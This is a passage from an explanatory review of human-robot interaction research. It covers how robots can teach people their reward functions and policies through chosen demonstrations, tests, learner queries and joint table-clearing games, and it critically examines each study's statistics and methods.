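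### Choosing what the viewer does not expect

The 2021 method measured information by comparing the robot's path with alternatives in which the robot takes one different action and then behaves optimally. This is quick to compute, but it produces some strange alternatives. In the scene where the robot drives through the mud, one alternative avoids the mud at first and then drives through it later. No set of weights in the delivery game would produce that route, so a viewer is unlikely to have expected it.

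Someone who has just seen the two-step detour knows that mud costs at least two steps, and may well think that it costs five. That person would expect the robot to make a four-step detour as well. When it drives straight through, the surprise shows them that mud costs less than they thought. Lee and colleagues therefore changed the method in 2022 to use the viewer's likely counterfactual as the alternative:

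w·(μ_robot − μ_viewer) ≥ 0

Here μ_viewer is the list of counts for the path that would be best under the weights the viewer has in mind. Those weights are unknown, so the algorithm samples several sets from the region that earlier demonstrations have left open. For each possible demonstration, it computes the path a viewer with each set of weights would expect, then combines the bounds that follow from the differences between those paths and the demonstration. It picks the demonstration that shrinks the region most, draws new samples from what is left, and repeats until no demonstration would shrink the region further. Huang and colleagues' observer, by contrast, kept the same candidates throughout.

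Lee and colleagues' second technique was to introduce the features gradually. In the delivery game, the first demonstrations would show the tradeoff between mud and steps, the next between recharging and steps, and the last among all three.

They tested both techniques on 216 people, again through Prolific, in four groups of 54, and analysed 212 after removing four with unusually poor results. People saw five demonstrations in the delivery game, five in a game with two kinds of costly tile, and seven in a new version of the skateboard game, and this time they could replay the demonstrations. Each group's demonstrations left the same final area, so a perfect learner would have learned the same amount in any group. The baseline groups saw demonstrations chosen by the 2021 method.

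| Choice of demonstrations | Features introduced | Easy tests correct | Hard tests correct | All tests correct | Median mental effort (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | All at once | 91% | 39% | 67% | 2 |
| Baseline | Gradually | 88% | 35% | 66% | 2 |
| Counterfactual | All at once | 75% | 42% | 63% | 2 |
| Counterfactual | Gradually | 91% | 45% | 68% | 3 |

Choosing demonstrations by counterfactuals made no significant difference to test scores overall (p = 0.49). It lowered scores on easy tests from 90 to 83 per cent (p = 0.002) and raised them on hard tests from 37 to 44 per cent (p = 0.048). People in the counterfactual groups also reported more mental effort (p = 0.03) and replayed demonstrations slightly more often. Introducing features gradually had no significant effect on scores by itself, and Lee and colleagues attribute this to there being only three features.

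Lee and colleagues conclude that counterfactual selection seems to help with hard tests but to require more effort. The four groups in the table suggest a more complicated explanation, because the loss on easy tests and the extra effort came from different groups. The loss came entirely from the group that met all the features at once, while the group that met them gradually did as well as the better baseline group. The gradual group reported the extra effort, even though the researchers had expected gradual introduction to reduce it. The gain on hard tests is also uncertain, since it only just reached significance when the researchers combined the groups in pairs.

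Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on which cases matter most for the job. The experiment used equal numbers of easy, medium and hard tests. Someone working with the robot in a real yard might face mostly easy cases, where the mud is either trivial to avoid or far too long to go around, and would then lose more than they gained. Hard cases would matter more to an engineer certifying the robot, who needs to know what it does when two routes are almost equally good.

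The 2022 study also graded the difficulty of tests with a new measure, which counts how many of the weights a viewer might plausibly hold would lead to the correct path. People got 86 per cent of the easy tests right, 71 per cent of the medium ones and 40 per cent of the hard ones. The new measure separated the tests well, though no better than the simpler measure had in 2021 with different games. It can in principle adapt to each person, but the experiment assumed that everyone had learned only whether each weight was positive or negative, so each test had the same grade for everybody.

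Both studies used small grids and three features. Real robots may have many more features, and the number of combinations to introduce one by one grows exponentially with the number of features. The 2021 paper cites evidence that people can reason about only around four variables at once, and suggests that a complicated robot could teach a simplified version of its policy. A partner who learned that version perfectly would still sometimes predict the robot's behavior incorrectly.

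In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) interpret the 2022 results as showing that people learned the concepts from later demonstrations better than those from earlier ones. The 2022 experiment didn't measure this directly, because it sorted its tests by difficulty rather than by when each concept had appeared. The interpretation is consistent with the results of the group that saw all the features at once and then struggled with easy tests. The researchers suspected that the lessons had moved on before people had grasped the basics. A fixed sequence of demonstrations can't detect this, so in 2024 they began testing people between lessons.

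## Adding tests, corrections and the learner's own requests

When two people watch the delivery robot drive through the same patch of mud, one may notice that the detour around it was too long, while the other decides that mud doesn't matter. To find out what each person has learned, Lee and colleagues ask them to draw the route they expect the robot to take in a new scene. An algorithm then uses the answer to choose what to show next.

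### From lesson to remedial test

The teaching runs in a loop. In the delivery game, it goes like this:

1. The algorithm picks a lesson, which is a small batch of related bounds on the weights. The first lesson might be that mud costs at least two steps but less than four.
2. It shows demonstrations that add one bound at a time, in this case the robot's two-step detour and then its drive through the mud.
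3. It sets a diagnostic test, in which the person draws the robot's route in a new scene. The scene looks unlike the demonstrations and contains distracting clutter, so copying a remembered path is unlikely to work.
4. If the route is wrong, the person immediately sees the correct one next to their own.
5. The person then watches a remedial demonstration, a simple scene that addresses the mistake they made.
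6. A remedial test follows, again with clutter. If the person fails it, the demonstrations stop, and they get only tests and feedback until they answer correctly. The next lesson then begins.

The mistake in step 5 may be about something other than the lesson's subject. The algorithm compares the person's route with the robot's to work out which bound would separate them. For example, someone who makes a long trip to a recharging station during a test about mud may need a demonstration about recharging.

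Step 6 relies on the *testing effect*, a finding from education research that people learn more when they spend some of their study time taking tests. Lee and colleagues also try to keep each example slightly beyond what the person already understands, so they need an up-to-date estimate of the person's understanding.

### A cloud of guesses about the learner

The 2022 method assumed that people kept every bound they had seen, so it is likely to misjudge what someone believes after they fail a test. Suppose a demonstration has shown that crossing mud is at least as bad as taking two extra steps, but the person then draws a route through mud to save two steps. Their answer implies that mud is at most as bad as two extra steps. The only weights that satisfy both bounds make mud exactly as bad as two extra steps, which the person probably doesn't believe.

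Lee and colleagues therefore use a *particle filter*, a standard method for tracking something that can't be observed directly. Each particle is a guess at the reward weights the learner has in mind, and has a number attached for how plausible that guess is. At the start, the guesses cover every possible set of weights in which a step costs something. The algorithm then updates them after each demonstration:

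new plausibility = old plausibility × fit with the bound

All guesses that satisfy the bound fit equally well. The fit of the others is multiplied by e^(−κd), where d is the guess's distance from the boundary and κ sets how quickly the fit falls. Lee and colleagues set κ to 2 because it worked well in trials.

This formula penalises wrong guesses gently. Suppose two guesses are right about steps and recharging but wrong about mud, so that both violate the bound from the two-step detour. The guess that mud is as bad as one step keeps about 79 per cent of the plausibility it would have had if it satisfied the bound, and the guess that mud earns the robot 3 points keeps about 39 per cent. The algorithm therefore allows for the learner having missed the point of the demonstration, and it takes several demonstrations to make a wrong guess negligible.

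A wrong test answer changes the plausibilities in the same way, but with the bound that answer implies. If the person drives through mud to save two steps, guesses that give mud a smaller penalty than two steps become relatively more plausible. When a few guesses hold nearly all the plausibility, the algorithm draws a new set that favours them. If an answer conflicts with almost every guess, the algorithm resets the whole set.

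The algorithm still chooses demonstrations by the counterfactual method from 2022, but it now takes the learner's possible weights from the cloud, so test answers help determine the counterfactuals. It picks weights that are far apart, because similar weights would lead the learner to expect similar routes.

### What the tests and corrections added

Lee and colleagues recruited 206 people through Prolific and taught each of them the delivery game and a skateboard game. One group saw only demonstrations, a second also took diagnostic tests with feedback, and a third went through the full loop. The median number of demonstrations and tests combined was the same in every group (11 for delivery and 22 for skateboard), so tests replaced some demonstrations.

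The researchers removed two people from the full-loop group. One had passed every diagnostic test, so never needed remedial teaching, and the other had failed similar tests so often that they seemed not to be paying attention. This left 68 people in each group, who then drew the robot's route in six new scenes per game.

Mean regret was 0.42 for demonstrations alone, 0.29 after tests and feedback, and 0.24 for the full loop. Only the difference between the full loop and demonstrations alone was significant (p = 0.027).

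Most of that difference came from the skateboard game, where regret was 0.33 after the full loop and 0.62 after demonstrations alone. The averages imply regrets of about 0.15 and 0.22, respectively, in the delivery game. Skateboard is harder because the value of fetching the board depends on how far away it is and how far the robot can ride it. The skateboard game also accounted for the 2022 results. Lee reanalysed them and found that choosing demonstrations by counterfactuals had raised scores on hard skateboard tests from 27 to 49 per cent but lowered scores on easy ones from 77 to 59 per cent, with no significant change in the other games.

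The experiment shows that people learned more from the full loop than from demonstrations alone, but not which part of the loop caused the difference. No group received remedial teaching chosen without the particle filter, so the benefit of tailoring is unknown. The full-loop group had also practised drawing routes, which was the task in the final assessment. The middle group had this practice too, and its score did not differ significantly from that of either other group.

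The tests and corrections did not raise people's ratings of their own understanding. In the skateboard game, people who got tests and feedback but no remedial teaching gave their lessons lower usability ratings than people who only watched demonstrations (2.64 against 3.21 out of 5, p = 0.006), and several people in the tested group asked for more demonstrations. Lee and colleagues suspect that learning you are wrong and then getting no further help is frustrating.

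### Does it help to know what the learner believes?

Qian, Huang and Unhelkar (2024), in *PPS*, came closer to testing the tailoring in isolation. (Harrison Huang is not the Huang of the car studies.) They used two simulated robots. One drives to the nearest odd-numbered door in a room, and the other does rescue jobs in a fixed order, such as putting out a fire before clearing debris.

Their algorithm tracks which candidate policy the learner expects, rather than which weights. It quizzes the learner on what the robot will do in situations where the candidates would act differently, and uses the answers to choose examples. It also estimates how well the learner takes in examples, starting at 50 per cent and then following the share of questions they get right. It therefore treats each example as having less effect on someone who makes many mistakes.

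Qian and colleagues first taught thirty students one version of each robot. They then told the students that a software update might have changed its behaviour, and showed them six examples of the new version. Everyone answered quizzes, but the answers affected the choice of examples for only half of the students. That half scored higher at ranking the robot's priorities, with 86 per cent against 71 for the door robot and 88 per cent against 77 for the rescue robot. Qian and colleagues call this improvement significant but give no statistical test, and each group had only 15 people.

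An earlier trial shows how hard it is to work out what someone believes. Qian and colleagues told 33 people online what each robot was trying to do, then checked whether the algorithm could infer this from 12 quiz answers. For the rescue robot, it identified the right policy for 12 people and a nearly identical one for another 7. For the door robot, it identified the right policy for only 2 people and a nearly identical one for another 12.

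The algorithm may not have been entirely at fault. On average, people answered only about six of the 12 questions about the door robot correctly, so many of them may not have held the belief the researchers had tried to give them. Similarly, Lee and colleagues measured how well people predicted the robot's routes, but not whether the particle filter's guesses matched what people believed.

### Explaining and correcting mistakes

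Schoolteachers sometimes show pupils a wrong answer and ask them to find the error. Narayan's thesis, *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2025), applies this method to teaching people how a robot chooses its actions. It cites a study of children learning decimals, in which those who explained and corrected wrong answers did better on a later test.

Narayan used the same two games and the middle version of the loop, with tests and feedback but no remedial teaching. Fourteen people took the tests in the usual way, by drawing the robot's route. Another 13 also typed an explanation of their route. The remaining 12 saw an incorrect route, explained what was wrong with it, then drew and explained the correct one. The incorrect routes were common mistakes from Lee and colleagues' study, such as sending the robot through mud in the belief that mud carries a smaller penalty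 than two steps.

All 39 people took a test straight after the lessons, and 30 returned for another one 24 to 36 hours later. The three groups did not differ significantly in the number of correct routes on either test (p = 0.528 and p = 0.873).

According to the thesis's abstract, the findings nevertheless suggest better retention from erroneous examples and explanations. On average, both groups that wrote explanations got more routes right on the second test than on the first, while the control group got fewer right. But the changes in correct routes (p = 0.590) and in regret (p = 0.234) did not differ significantly between the groups.

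The self-explanation group had the largest fall in regret, but five of its 13 members did not return, compared with two from each of the other groups. Those who returned may have been more motivated. Narayan acknowledges that the results were not significant and estimates that a proper test would need 20 to 40 people per group.

The explanations are more informative than the scores. Two coders sorted 363 explanations by 25 people and agreed on 78 per cent of those they both read. Fifteen people reasoned mainly about rewards and costs. Four mostly restated the task, three mostly described how confident or confused they were, two mostly copied earlier demonstrations, and one fitted none of these categories. One of the 15 described "testing my theory of green's value" (a green shape represented the recharging station).

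This supports using IRL as a rough model of how people learn from demonstrations in these games. It is better evidence than the comments Lee's coders sorted, because those were optional, whereas Narayan required everyone in two of her groups to explain themselves. Only two people mainly copied, which also suggests that most were looking for the reasons behind the robot's routes.

People's written explanations are much weaker evidence for the detailed model in the particle filter. A person can write that a detour "is not worth it" without having compared several sets of weights or worked out any bounds. Asking for an explanation may also have prompted people to look for trade-offs they would have ignored. The seven people who restated the task or described their confidence could have reasoned in almost any way. Lage and colleagues had already found that people's approach varied with the setting,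 and a small grid with a few visible features probably makes trade-offs unusually easy to think about.

The 15 people who reasoned about rewards and costs also predicted the robot's routes better than most of the others. Narayan suggests that this way of reasoning may help people learn. It could also be that people who already understood a trade-off found it easier to write about. Each of the other categories contained only one to four people, so the comparison is weak evidence.

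### Letting the learner ask

An algorithm has to guess what confuses a person, but the person may already know. *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents* (Qian and Unhelkar, 2022) let people set up a situation on the screen and ask what the robot would do in it.

The researchers taught 24 people about three simulated robots. Two were earlier versions of the door and rescue robots, and the third sorted waste from a conveyor belt. For each robot, people could see 25 examples, each showing one action in one situation. Each person learned about one robot only from examples an algorithm chose, about another only from examples they requested, and about the third from a mixture of the two, in proportions they chose. The researchers varied which method went with which robot. Afterwards, people answered 20 multiple-choice questions about the robot's actions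 and ranked its objectives.

People averaged 75 per cent on the multiple-choice questions. The mixture produced higher scores than machine-chosen examples for all three robots, with the largest gap for the recycling robot (90 per cent against 68). But the mixture did only about as well as requested examples alone, and the teaching method had no significant effect on people's predictions (p = 0.17) or their ranking of objectives (p = 0.22). Only their ratings of the experience differed significantly, and that result was marginal (p = 0.049).

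The advantage over machine-chosen examples, even if real, may not come from interactivity. The machine-only condition used Huang and colleagues' algorithm from the car study, while the mixture used Qian and Unhelkar's algorithm, which plans several examples ahead. Machine-chosen examples also came in runs of five consecutive actions, so 25 of them covered only five stretches of behaviour, whereas someone making requests could ask about 25 unrelated situations. Each person used a different method for each robot, so the 90 and 68 per cent figures come from two different groups of eight people.

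Ninety-two per cent of participants rated the examples they requested as important to their learning. Three quarters wanted both requested and machine-chosen examples, and preferred to choose the balance themselves. Several said they used requests to test a theory about the robot's priorities or to check unusual cases. This fits the idea that machine-chosen examples can give people a first impression, which they then refine by asking questions. In this study, people who relied on requests did about as well as those who had both kinds of example. Requests alone could still leave gaps, because someone who doesn't realise that a robot avoids even-numbered doors is unlikely to ask about them.

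Many people found the door robot the hardest to understand, although it had only 400 possible situations, compared with about 80,000 for the recycling robot. Qian and Unhelkar suggest this was because it sometimes drove backwards, which people didn't expect. If so, the number of situations a robot can face doesn't reliably predict how much teaching its partner will need.

### Trying things on a real robot

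In an on-screen simulation, people can ask only about situations that the programmers included. The simulation may also leave out a real robot's physical limits, such as what its cameras fail to recognise. *Interactively Explaining Robot Policies to Humans in Integrated Virtual and Physical Training* (Qian and Unhelkar, 2024) compares virtual and physical training using a robot that picks up blocks from a table and sorts them into bins. The robot prefers tall blocks to small ones, and red to green among blocks of the same height.

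Twenty-four people learned about the robot from examples chosen by a machine and examples they requested themselves. The control group saw only animations, while the other group could also watch the real robot. Both groups then predicted what the robot would do in ordinary situations and in ones its programming didn't allow for, such as several blocks in one place, unfamiliar objects or a change in lighting.

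In ordinary situations, the control group scored 97 per cent and the other group 100 per cent. In the unexpected situations, they scored 75 and 81 per cent, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.20). Qian and Unhelkar suggest that people could often correctly guess that the robot would ignore an object it didn't recognise.

People with access to the real robot also spent about four times as long learning, which could have produced a small improvement by itself. The control group spent an average of 3.4 minutes and requested about 47 examples. Those with access to the real robot spent 5.3 minutes on about 54 animations, then another 8.2 minutes on about 10 physical examples.

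The requests show what a person might want to know before relying on a robot. One participant offered it a green packet of chewing gum and some green marker pens to see whether it would treat them as green blocks. Another put a shoe on the table. Both were testing what the robot could recognise rather than its preferences among blocks. A demonstration of normal sorting would never reveal this.

### Teaching a whole team

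Jayaraman, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Robot Minds*, describe a crew building shelters after an earthquake with the help of a robot that fetches supplies. The crew has to learn quickly how the robot handles rubble and when it needs to recharge. Teaching each member separately would take too long, but a single lesson for everyone might bore some and confuse others.

They adapted the closed loop so that the whole team sees the same demonstrations and takes the same tests, an approach that Jayaraman, Steinfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive group machine teaching for human group inverse reinforcement learning*, had outlined the year before. The algorithm keeps a particle filter for each member, but it still has to decide whose beliefs the next demonstration should address. Jayaraman and colleagues compared four options:

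- the beliefs of the member who knows least
- the beliefs of the member who knows most
- the team's *common belief*, which favours weights that fit everyone's test answers
- the team's *joint belief*, which favours weights that fit at least one member's answers

For the common belief, the algorithm scores how well a guess fits each member's answers and multiplies the scores, so one poor fit makes the guess less plausible. For the joint belief, it uses only the highest score.

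So far they have tested this only on simulated learners. They ran 300 teams of three, made up of novices, proficient learners or both, with learning rates estimated from people in an earlier study. On average, teaching a team together took 7.67 rounds of demonstrations, tests and feedback, while teaching its members one at a time took 17.13, or about six per learner. Group teaching therefore saves the robot's time but keeps each learner in lessons slightly longer, partly because the group moves on only when everyone has learned the current lesson.

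The four options did not differ significantly overall in how long teams took to learn (p = 0.74) or how much they knew at the end (p = 0.16). However, teams of proficient learners ended up knowing more when the demonstrations addressed the team's combined beliefs, while teams of novices ended up knowing more when the demonstrations addressed one member's beliefs. A robot would therefore need to know how quickly people learn before it could choose well. The simulated learners also couldn't talk to each other, whereas a real crew member who had understood the robot's limits could explain them to the others.

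## Clearing a table together: joint demonstrations against a score sheet

In the experiments described so far, the robot did its job alone and people only had to predict what it would do. Someone who shares a job with a robot also has to know which parts of it are theirs. In *Machine Teaching of Collaborative Policies for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tried to teach people this in a simulated game. A person and a robot move toy ducks and Lego pieces from a table into a tray. At each step, both choose at the same time whether to pick up one item or nothing. If they reach for the same item, the pickup fails and the step is wasted. They have a limited number of steps to clear the table, and their goal is to score as many points as possible.

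### One score for two players

Morris and colleagues model this as a *two-player Markov game*, which extends the Markov decision process to two decision-makers. The partners act simultaneously, so the next state depends on both of their actions. A single joint reward function scores the team:

R = w·φ(s, a_h, a_r, s′)

Here s is the state before the step, s′ is the state after it, and a_h and a_r are the human's and the robot's actions. Because the features φ depend on both actions, "the human picks up a duck" and "the robot picks up a duck" can have different weights. Both partners can see the whole table and know the rules, but only the robot knows the weights.

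The following constructed example uses invented numbers. The table holds one duck and one lego, each step costs the team 1 point, and the points for an item depend on who picks it up:

| Item | Points if the human takes it | Points if the robot takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Duck | 4 | 5 |
| Lego | 3 | 1 |

The team's score for the step depends on the combination of choices:

| | Robot takes the duck | Robot takes the lego | Robot takes nothing |
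|---|---|---|---|
| **Human takes the duck** | −1 (collision) | 4 | 3 |
| **Human takes the lego** | 7 | −1 (collision) | 2 |
| **Human takes nothing** | 4 | 0 | −1 |

The best choice is for the human to take the lego and the robot to take the duck, which scores 3 + 5 − 1 = 7. But a person who looks only at the human column of the first table will reach for the duck, because it is worth 4 and the lego is worth 3. The robot reaches for the duck too, and the team scores −1. If they have a step left and the person switches to the lego, they finish with a total of 6.

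The person has to add up the points for each combination. Checking who earns more for each item gives the right answer here, but it doesn't always work. If the duck were worth 6 to the human, the human would earn more than the robot for either item but should still take the lego, because that split scores 7 and the reverse scores 6.

Sometimes the human's best choice is to do nothing. If the duck is the only item on the table, the team scores 4 when the robot takes it and 3 when the human does. But "leave the ducks to the robot" is no more reliable as a general rule than "the robot avoids mud". With two ducks and one step left, the human should take one, because the team then scores 8 instead of 4.

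### Where the roles come from

A robot might earn fewer points for a lego because its gripper struggles with small bricks. Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2023), in *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks*, describe limits of this kind as *contribution constraints*, which affect how each partner takes part in a shared job. They build the team's reward from three parts:

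R = R_task + R_robot + R_human

The first part rewards progress on the job, whoever makes it. The other two reward or penalise each partner's own actions. For example, a robot with a two-fingered gripper may drop smooth bowls and glass cups when unloading a dishwasher, so it gets a low individual reward for picking them up. It can handle plates more safely because they stand upright.

One of their examples shows why a partner can't work out the roles from the robot's preferences alone. Three bowls and a cup need moving. The individual reward for moving a bowl is 4 for either partner, but the reward for the cup is 7 for the robot and 10 for the human. The robot earns most from the cup, but the team earns 3 points more if the human moves it.

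A role constraint in this sense is a soft preference rather than a hard limit, so the best division of work can change with what is on the table. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may have other limits, such as deadlines. They also point out that R_human depends only on the human's own actions, so it can't represent how the human wants the robot to behave. Even in their dishwasher example, where the human doesn't trust the robot with glassware, the model can represent that distrust only as the human's preference for unloading the glassware themselves. A joint reward function whose features depend on both partners' actions can represent the distrust directly.

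In the table-clearing game, the robot knows the whole reward function and the human has to learn it, whereas in Zhao and colleagues' study, as in most research on shared rewards, the robot has to learn what the human prefers.

### Choosing which tables to show

Each joint demonstration shows the robot and an ideal human partner clearing one table from start to finish without mistakes. The items differ from table to table, but the points stay the same. Morris and colleagues assume that people learn from these demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning, so each one sets bounds on the weights. In the constructed example, a viewer who sees the human take the lego and the robot take the duck can conclude:

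w(human, lego) + w(robot, duck) ≥ w(human, duck) + w(robot, lego)

This is correct, since 8 is more than 5, but it doesn't determine the individual weights. The robot might earn more than the human for ducks, or the human might earn far more than the robot for legos. A second demonstration with only a duck, which the human leaves to the robot, narrows the possibilities by showing that w(robot, duck) ≥ w(human, duck).

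To find the fewest demonstrations that teach the whole policy, Morris and colleagues use the set-cover method that Lee had adapted for a robot working alone. The demonstrations have to bring the learner's loss below a small threshold:

Loss = w*·(μ* − μ̂)

Here w* is the true set of weights, μ* gives the feature counts under the robot's best joint policy, and μ̂ gives the feature counts under the joint policy the learner would choose. The loss is therefore the regret of the learner's plan for both partners. Someone who thinks the human should take the duck and the robot the lego has a loss of 7 − 4 = 3.

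In the actual game, though, the person controls only half of the plan. If the person and the robot both reach for the duck, they collide. On the last step, the team then loses 8 points compared with the best choice. With time to try again, it may lose only 1. The formula can therefore give a wrong estimate of how much a misunderstanding would matter in play.

The number of demonstrations also depends on how crowded the tables can be. Morris and colleagues define the complexity of a scene by the maximum number of items of each type. If they allow up to four of each, the algorithm can still choose simpler tables, but it needs fewer demonstrations because it can also choose tables that reveal several bounds at once. A crowded table might show who takes which items, when one partner waits and whether waiting is worth an extra step, but the viewer has to follow all of this in one clip.

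An ideal learner can learn as much from a few crowded tables as from many simple ones. To find out which suits people better, Morris and colleagues picked easy, medium and hard sets of demonstrations along this trade-off. They describe sets with fewer items per type as more complex in a chart caption but as less complex in the main text, which makes their labels slightly confusing. If "easy" follows the main text, the easy set had the simplest tables but also the most demonstrations.

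### A pilot with twelve people

Morris and colleagues divided 12 people evenly among four groups. Three groups watched easy, medium or hard demonstrations. The fourth got a score sheet they could consult while playing. It listed the points each partner would earn for each item and the points lost for each step. Everyone played under four sets of rewards that called for different divisions of work.

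The researchers measured each team's score as a share of the best possible score. They also asked people to pick the team's strategy from a list. People then rated how smoothly the team worked together, how well they had learned, whether they could apply what they had learned, and how well the robot had communicated.

The group that saw easy demonstrations had the best team performance and gave the highest ratings. The score-sheet group was the worst at identifying the team's strategy, even though it had all the numbers that determined the strategy.

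With only three people per group, one unusually good or bad player could have produced either result. If all four methods worked equally well, the easy group would still rank first about one time in four, and the score-sheet group would rank last on the strategy question just as often. Morris and colleagues report no significance tests. They also report ages of 18 to 21 with a mean of 22.67, which is impossible. The range is probably wrong, because the standard deviation of 2.66 is also too large for it.

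Even if the differences are real, their causes are unclear. The easy group may have done well because its tables were simple or because it saw more of them. The strategy question favoured people who had watched demonstrations, since they had seen the strategy used, while the score-sheet group had to work it out by adding up combinations. But the score-sheet group could look up the points during the game, and the others had to remember what they had seen.

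The team's score is also a loose measure of what people understood. Someone could copy the human's part in the demonstrations without learning any trade-offs, and someone who had learned nothing beforehand could find out from a collision that the robot's objective favored the ducks. The pilot had no group without teaching, so it can't show how much either method helped.

The pilot suggests that people can see every number and still not work out the division of work that follows from them. This is plausible, since even one duck and one lego require a lot of adding up. It also fits Lee's finding that people who had a single robot's weights on the screen predicted its routes poorly, although other experiments with direct reward information have had different results. But the abstract's claim that the results "validate demonstrations as a method" is too strong for a study of this size.

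No larger version of the comparison seems to have followed. Zhao's March 2025 publication list includes the study only as a workshop paper, which won a poster prize. Zhao's doctoral thesis, *Integrating Learning and Collaboration for Human-Robot Alignment* (2026), focuses on how robots learn from people and when they should ask for help.

### Do people look only at their own column?

Experiments suggest that people working in pairs don't always minimize their own effort. In *Rationality in Joint Action*, Török, Pomiechowska and colleagues (2019) had pairs move an object across a touchscreen, with one partner dragging it halfway and the other dragging it the rest of the way. The person who went first tended to choose the route that was shortest for the pair, even when this meant more dragging for themselves. A person with a score sheet may therefore be willing to take the less valuable item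 for the team's sake. But Török's participants could see the distances on the screen, whereas a person with a score sheet has to do some arithmetic to compare points.

People may not calculate the pair's total effort at all. In the first experiment in *Dyads use heuristics to minimise time costs during joint action* (Azaad and Sebanz, 2025), 20 people working in pairs chose between a goal that required both partners to drag an object and a goal that required only one partner to drag it. They favoured the shared goal when it was closer, even if it required more dragging in total. Azaad and Sebanz conclude from this and two further experiments that people try to save time, and partly use distance as a shortcut for judging how long a goal will take.

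People also chose the shared goal more than half the time when both goals were equally far away, even though sharing doubled the total dragging. This preference for joining in could be a problem in the table-clearing game, where the best choice is sometimes to take nothing. A demonstration in which the human partner waits would at least show that waiting is allowed and useful, which isn't clear from a score sheet that lists only items and points.

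The layout of the score sheet may also matter. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025) asked 20 people questions about how teams of simulated robots divided up their tasks. Each person used two kinds of summary. One showed a separate flowchart for each robot, side by side, with that robot's most likely sequence of tasks highlighted. The other had a table of which robots did which tasks together and a list of rules about the order of tasks. On average, people answered 3.1 out of 6 questions correctly with the flowcharts and 4.25 with the table and rules, a significant difference.

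Boggess and colleagues point out that the separate flowcharts may mislead people, because each robot's most likely sequence may not be part of what the team is most likely to do. Reading a score sheet one column at a time carries a similar risk. The participants in the Boggess study were onlookers who never had to choose an action, but the better summary still consisted of written tables and rules. The score-sheet group in the pilot might have done better without any demonstrations if they had been given a table of combined scores, like the second one in the constructed example.

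Some evidence also suggests that watching a team work isn't always enough. Pandya, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested 49 people and analysed data from 43. In one task, a person and a simulated robot each had to fetch a treasure from behind a door, which opened only while the other stood on a button. Several plans would work, so the partners had to settle on the same one. Before the first game, the robot showed one group a plan as pictures of key moments, a second group a video that paused at those moments, and a third group a plain video. A fourth group got no explanation.

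Both groups that saw the key moments finished the first game significantly faster than the group with no explanation, but the plain-video group did not. The direct comparison between the two kinds of video was not significant, so this doesn't establish that key moments work better than plain video. The key moments also came with short written descriptions, which may explain the benefit. In a simpler task, where the partners only had to avoid bumping into each other, all three kinds of explanation sped up the first game.

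These people had no score sheet and were learning which plan the robot had in mind, not how many points each action was worth. The experiment therefore doesn't repeat the pilot's comparison, but it gives a reason to doubt that joint demonstrations always work without some explanation in words. The explanations made no significant difference when people later played with a new robot that followed a random plan without announcing it. By then everyone had played the game several times, and Pandya and colleagues think this practice had probably taught them how to adapt.

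## Reading the reward function and the rules

A robot's designers could skip the demonstrations and give its partner the reward function. For the delivery robot, this would be a card listing −3 for mud, 3.5 for recharging and −1 for each step. The partner would have to work out the robot's route from these numbers.

In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) planned to compare this approach with other ways of explaining a reward function. They had in mind a robot that learns what a person wants and must show them what it has learned so far. The same explanations would also suit a robot with a fixed objective.

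### Six kinds of explanation

Sanneman and Shah sort explanations into two types. *Feature-space* explanations describe the features and their weights, while *policy-space* explanations show the resulting behaviour.

| Family | Explanation | What the delivery robot's partner would see |
|---|---|---|
| Feature space | Direct reward function | Every feature with its weight |
| Feature space | Feature subset | Only the most important features, such as mud and recharging |
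| Feature space | Abstraction | A few broad features, such as "rough ground" for mud, gravel and puddles |
| Policy space | Trajectory demonstrations | Whole routes, such as the best and the worst |
| Policy space | Policy summary | Short clips from the situations that matter most |
| Policy space | Decomposed rewards | A chart for each possible action, with separate bars for mud, steps and recharging |

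For policy summaries, Sanneman and Shah planned to use an existing definition of which situations matter most. For each action in a situation, the algorithm computes the total reward the robot can expect if it takes that action and behaves optimally afterwards. It then picks the situations with the largest gap between the best action and the worst, where a mistake would lose the most reward. These may not be the near-ties between two routes that put tight bounds on the weights. A summary could therefore show clearly that the robot avoids disasters but leave its partner unsure how many extra steps it would take to avoid a patch of mud.

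Decomposed rewards show that trade-off. In the muddy yard, the chart for the straight route would have a bar of −4 for steps and one of −3 for mud, and the chart for the detour would have only a bar of −6 for steps. The person can see that the robot takes two more steps to avoid the 3-point penalty for mud.

The direct reward function is the most complete explanation, but Sanneman and Shah warned that people might struggle with it. The function may have too many features to think about at once, or its features may mean nothing to a person, as can happen when the robot uses deep reinforcement learning. Even someone who understands every weight may be unable to turn them into a plan. Sanneman and Shah therefore predicted that feature-space explanations would work better in simple settings and policy-space explanations in complicated ones.

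### Four tests of understanding

They also proposed four ways to test what a person has learned. In the *free response* test, people describe in their own words how they think the robot makes decisions, and coders turn each answer into a set of features and comparisons between them. In *feature sub-selection*, people pick the features they think the robot uses from a list that also includes ones it doesn't, then give their picks relative weights. These tests can show whether people know which features matter, while Huang and colleagues and Lee assumed that they do.

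Both use the same score:

overlap = (items in both the person's set and the robot's) ÷ (items in either set)

Suppose the robot's set is {mud, steps, mud matters more than steps}. Someone who lists all three items but adds shade shares three items with the robot out of four altogether, and scores 3/4. If they also rank shade below both mud and steps, they add two more wrong items, and the score falls to 3/6.

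The overlap score depends on the order of the weights but not on their sizes. A person who believes that mud is as bad as ten steps gets the maximum score for having the right features in the right order, but would wrongly expect the robot to make an eight-step detour around a single patch. This is a serious gap for a partner trying to predict the robot's route.

The other two tests are about behaviour. In *preference elicitation*, people see several trajectories and choose the one that is best by the robot's reward function, much as Huang and colleagues' participants chose between paths for the car. The score is the share of questions they get right. In the *best demonstration* test, they draw the best route themselves, as in Lee's experiments, and the score is:

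1 − (reward of the best route − reward of the person's route) ÷ reward of the best route

If the best route earns 10 and the person's route earns 7, the score is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. But the formula divides by zero if the best reward is zero, and it scores worse routes above the best one if the best reward is negative. In the muddy yard, the best route earns −6 and the straight route through the mud earns −7. Someone who draws the straight route scores 1 − 1/(−6), or about 1.17, while a perfect answer scores 1.

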